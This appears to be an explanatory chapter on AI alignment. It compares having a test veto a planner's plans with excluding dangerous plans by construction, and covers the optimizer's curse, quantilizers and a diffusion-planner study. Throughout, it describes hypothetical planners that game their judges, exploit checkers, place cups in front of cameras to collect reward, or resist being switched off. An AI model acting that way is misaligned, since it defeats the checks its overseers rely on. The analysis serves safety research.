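In this example, a restriction on the machine should separate the test from the outside world. If the machine is connected to the internet, the only remaining boundary is a sentence in the prompt, which cannot block anything. That sentence might even make a break-in more likely, since a model has less reason to hold back if it believes its targets are simulated. An ordinary program could try to reach an outside address before each test, and a successful connection would reveal the mistake before the model could act on it.

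## Whether to search for plans and then veto the bad ones

A connection check gives the same answer however clever the model is, because it doesn't read anything the model wrote. Most tests of plans do have to judge something the planner wrote. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, think such tests get less reliable as planners get better. They conclude that designers should keep dangerous plans from arising at all instead of relying on a veto. Their argument has four steps:

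1. A strong search examines many plans.
2. Every test makes some mistakes.
3. Choosing the best-scoring plan that passes the test favours plans on which the test is mistaken.
4. So strengthening the search makes the test less reliable.

### How many bad plans get through

Suppose a planner produces 1,000 candidates, 10% of them are unsafe, and the test misses 1% of the unsafe ones. The chance that the test catches all 100 unsafe plans is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one gets through about 63% of the time. The chance of missing at least one is about 10% with 100 candidates and almost 100% with 10,000.

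This assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. If the 100 unsafe plans are ten ideas with ten near-copies of each, and the test treats copies alike, the chance that any get through falls to about 10%, but when the test misses an idea, all ten copies get through. Adding a second test that also misses 1% would reduce the 63% to 1%, but only if the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, which they probably aren't if both tests are language models trained on much the same text.

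The planner also doesn't necessarily carry out an unsafe plan that gets through. On average, one unsafe plan passes along with up to 900 safe ones. If the planner picks among them at random, it picks an unsafe plan about 0.1% of the time, and a bigger search doesn't change that. If unsafe plans always outscore safe ones, it picks an unsafe plan whenever any get through, which happens 63% of the time. The argument therefore depends on how closely a plan's score is related to its danger.

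How highly a plan scores is often closely related to whether it is banned, because designers seldom ban things that no planner would want to do. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that if an AI system was attempting a behaviour before its designers banned it, that behaviour probably scored highly. Rob's managers had a reason to ban the mail room only because one of the shortest routes goes through it.

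### Choosing by score

Scores contain errors too, so the plan with the highest score tends to be one that the scorer has overrated. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and each score has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 10 plans is then overrated by 15 points on average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 32 and the highest-scoring of a million by 49. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

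Searching more can still lead to a better plan. If the plans' real values vary as much as the errors do, half of the winner's lead is real. In the second column of the table, the winner's real value keeps rising with the number of candidates. The units are standard deviations, and an average plan is worth 0.

The last two columns add a different kind of error. One plan in 10,000 now gets a higher score than any plan without this error, but is worth only as much as an average plan.

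| Candidates | Winner's real value, ordinary errors only | Chance that a fooling plan wins | Winner's average real value, with fooling plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 10% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

When some plans can fool the test, more searching helps up to a point and then loses all of that gain. If those plans are harmful, the average falls below zero. A stronger search therefore makes a test less reliable if the test has rare but very large errors. This conclusion is much weaker for tests whose errors are all modest, such as a distance sensor that is accurate to within a few centimetres.

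The table treats candidates as random draws, but a planner that understands its scorer could search for plans that fool it and find one much sooner. Where one AI system checks another, FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) expects the main system to be more likely to exploit its checker if it has an incentive to, for instance because it is trained on the checker's output. Greater ability and more computing power also raise the risk. The risk is lower if the main system's goal has little to do with the checker's output.

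### Plans that go through walls

*Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of selection in diffusion planners, which learn from recordings of past behaviour. To make a plan, a diffusion planner starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a plausible sequence of future states. The planner in the study makes 50 plans, and a neural network estimates how valuable each one is. The planner carries out the first action of the plan with the highest estimate and then plans again.

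The network estimates a plan's long-term value and does not separately check whether its first steps are possible, so the planner can choose an impossible plan. When the researchers raised the number of candidate plans to 500 in a simulated maze, the planner could select paths that went through walls or left the maze.

Their remedy was an additional test that uses a second network, trained on the same recordings, to predict what follows each action. The test compares these predictions with the first ten steps of each plan, discards the worst-matching 20% of plans, and slightly lowers the scores of the rest according to how poorly they match. Across 18 simulated tasks, this raised the average score from 95.59 to 97.69. The gain was largest on kitchen tasks, from 81.8 to 85.6, and in the simple mazes it was small enough to be due to chance. Making the test too strict lowered performance because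 it discarded good plans or led the planner to select predictable plans over valuable ones.

This is evidence that choosing by score can favour bad plans, but the average scores don't show how often an impossible plan was chosen, or how quickly the problem grows with the number of candidates. These planners also weren't designed to fool the scorer. The remedy improved the test and left the generator unchanged. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which generating plans freely and ranking them afterwards did better than steering the generator towards high-value plans.

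### Searches that work against their designers

Arbital, a website with articles on AI alignment, credits the non-adversarial principle to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. According to this principle, developers should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it.

Suppose the designers of an agent don't want it to use the internet. Under the principle, they should first ask how to build an agent that wouldn't look for a connection even if it could get one. They should still disconnect the machine in case they have made a mistake, but their plan shouldn't depend on that. If the agent does search for a way out, the designers have to hope that the search fails, and it may cover routes they never thought of.

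The principle requires more than excluding actions by construction. Removing an agent's command for opening web pages changes what it can write down, but the agent still has a reason to look for another way online if being online would make its goal easier to reach.

The principle is hard to apply because useful searches tend to include harmful ones. A clever enough robot that looks for every way to make sure Sam gets coffee will notice that it can't deliver anything after somebody has switched it off. Supporters of the principle regard this as a major unsolved problem.

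A related argument concerns planners that aim only for a good rating. Suppose Rob's managers rate each plan from 1 to 10. One planner aims to get coffee to Sam and uses the ratings to choose among a few routes. Another aims only for high ratings. If the managers are slightly too generous to politely worded plans, the first planner may occasionally benefit by accident, but the second has a reason to study the managers and write whatever earns a 10, whether or not any coffee arrives. Making the managers more careful doesn't remove this reason. Proponents therefore recommend giving the planner the goal itself rather than somebody's opinion of its plans.

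Critics reply that giving a planner the right goal is just as hard. If its trainers reward the deliveries they see on camera, it may learn to put cups in front of the camera. It would then pursue the wrong goal as hard as the other planner pursued ratings. The critics also say that a judge only has to be good enough that this particular planner can't exploit its errors. They would let the judge see the planner's reasoning as well as the finished plan.

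Supporters of exclusion by construction doubt that a judge could keep catching a capable planner's bad plans. Judging a plan is usually easier than making one, but perhaps not when the planner can predict how the judge evaluates plans and tailors its own to match. Some critics also worry that a developer who gives up strong search might lose to one who doesn't. Supporters answer that a planner wastes computation by searching through plans designed to fool its own judgment, and that a sensible planner would avoid doing so.

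The argument seems convincing as a reason not to make a high rating a planner's only goal, but it is a much weaker objection to checking plans from a planner that has a different goal.

### Reaching a forbidden outcome by permitted steps

One argument against relying on exclusion is that designers usually describe the actions they want to rule out, but the harm comes from the actions' effects.

Suppose a delivery robot is scored on how many parcels it drops off per hour. It drops off 40 an hour by leaving them against a fire exit. The designers remove that spot from its list of places, so the robot leaves the parcels one metre to the side, where they still block the door, and drops off 39. If it took them to the post room, it would drop off only 30.

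Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. If designers exclude the behaviour a system ranks highest, the next best may be the most similar behaviour that the exclusion doesn't cover. In the example, the small drop from 40 to 39 should worry the designers, because a plan that scores almost the same probably does almost the same thing.

The designers could ban a wider area, but that might also exclude harmless places. Or they could list the permitted places, such as the post room and the reception desk, so that nowhere near the fire exit is allowed. A list works well for a robot with one job, but an agent meant to handle whatever comes up needs a much longer one, in which mistakes are more likely.

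A test that predicted whether the door could still open would reject both bad plans, and so would a shield whose model included the door.

### Two harmless actions

Some harms arise only from a combination of actions. A cleaning robot may be allowed to bleach the bathroom floor and to pour an acidic descaler down the floor drain. Each action is fine alone, but acid and bleach together release chlorine, a poisonous gas.

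Suppose bleaching and descaling take 10 minutes each and rinsing the floor thoroughly takes 5. Bleaching, rinsing and then descaling takes 25 minutes and is safe. Skipping the rinse saves 5 minutes but fills the room with gas. A robot that copies a careful cleaner's routine will rinse because the routine includes it, but one that searches for the fastest way to finish both jobs will find the dangerous plan, whose steps are all permitted.

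A designer who knows the chemistry can add a feature that records whether bleach is on the floor, and allow descaling only when it isn't. But it is hard to know which combinations to look for. With 100 permitted actions there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, before counting the order in which the robot performs them.

One rule about effects, such as "never release a poisonous gas", would cover many of these combinations. Either design could use it, given a model that covers enough chemistry. But to exclude every violation in advance, a program must work out the effects of every combination the planner could produce, which may take far too much computation, as it does for some shields. A test only has to work out the effects of the plans it receives.

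### Dangers that a planner cannot represent

A planner that can't represent a danger may have trouble recognizing it when it comes from somewhere else. For example, a chess programmer might decide that giving up the queen is nearly always a mistake and remove such moves from the generator. If the program uses the same generator to predict its opponent's replies, it will never anticipate a queen sacrifice. Similarly, an accounting agent with no way to represent fraud couldn't commit it on purpose, but it also couldn't notice a forged invoice or warn anybody about it. The networks trained with action masks had a milder form of this problem, since they barely distinguished a ladder from bare floor.

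The designer can give the planner one notation for its own actions and a richer one for predicting what others will do. This would fix the chess program, but it is riskier for an agent that can influence people. If the agent can predict how Sam will respond to a message, it can also choose a message that gets Sam to take an action the agent has no command for, so the missing command restricts the agent less as its predictions of other people become more accurate.

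Rejected plans can also serve as a warning, much like the invalid strings from molecule generators. If a test used to reject 1% of an agent's plans and now rejects 20%, developers should find out why. The rejection rate becomes less informative if developers train the planner on the rejections because, as FAR AI warns, that gives the planner an incentive to get past the test.

Tests are also easier to correct, and so are masks that a separate program computes. If a restriction is instead part of the notation a neural network was trained on, the designers may have to change the notation and retrain the network.

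### Do capable planners generate and test?

Few good planners work quite as the argument from selection assumes, by producing many plans and comparing them. Fast Downward follows estimates of the distance to the goal, and MuZero's search mostly follows moves that its network rates as probable. People going to a shop may think of two or three routes. If they compare three and their estimates have random errors, they overrate the winner by less than one standard deviation of those errors on average.

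But training also selects among plans, so those three candidates are not random draws. If developers have rewarded a network a million times for plans that a judge liked, the first plan it proposes may fool the judge. Counting only the plans it considers while running would miss nearly all of this selection.

Counting the plans a system considers and rejects can be difficult. MuZero builds a search tree, so a researcher can list every move it considered and rejected. A language model may write out some alternatives and evaluate others in calculations that never appear in the text. It may also choose an action without considering any alternatives, in which case a test would have nothing to choose between, though there would also be no rejected plans to worry about.

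An experiment could bypass this question for planners whose number of candidates is easy to change. Researchers would keep the scorer and the test fixed, raise the number of candidates from 10 to 10,000, and have people or a detailed simulator examine the winning plans. If the share of unsafe winners rises, the selection argument holds for that planner. A matching experiment would let a planner with built-in exclusions search more and count how often it reaches a forbidden outcome by permitted steps. The maze with 500 candidates is close to the first experiment, but its bad plans were impossible rather than dangerous.

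The two designs can also support each other. The image that a face-recognition program scores highest, out of all possible images, might look like noise to a person. If the candidates come only from a generator trained on photographs of faces, the winner is much more likely to look like a face. Restricting the generator protects the test from the strange inputs on which it is least reliable. In the earlier calculation, a generator that reduced the unsafe share from 10% to 0.1% would reduce the chance of a bad plan getting through from 63% to 1%. This protection is incomplete, since the diffusion planners also learned from real examples and still produced paths through walls.

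### Limiting the search

If selection pressure is the problem, designers can also apply less of it. Arbital uses the term "mild optimization" for an AI system that, when told to paint one car pink, does so without going on to paint everything else.

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, proposed a precise version called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability, for example the probability that a person would propose it. It then takes the best-scoring share *q* of that distribution and picks a plan from it at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. No plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. If a share *ε* of the base plans is disastrous, then

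chance of picking a disastrous plan ≤ *ε*/*q*.

This holds however badly the scorer errs, and nobody has to know which plans are disastrous. Suppose again that one plan in 10,000 fools the scorer and that *q* is 1%. The quantilizer picks a fooling plan at most 1% of the time, and its choice has an average real value of about 1.87. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a slightly higher average value, 2.07, but is a fooling plan 10% of the time. Capping the number of candidates works in much the same way, since the highest-scoring of 100 is also a fooling plan about 1% of the time.

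The guarantee applies to a single choice. An agent that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% risk of being bad, has a 63% chance of making at least one bad choice. A smaller *q* leads to better plans but weakens the guarantee, and in this example a *q* of one in 10,000 gives no guarantee at all.

The designer also needs a base distribution in which disastrous plans are rare. Plans that people would propose are a reasonable choice for errands and office work, which people have done many times without disaster. For a task that nobody has managed, almost none of those plans would succeed, and the few with high scores might mostly have them because of errors in the scorer.
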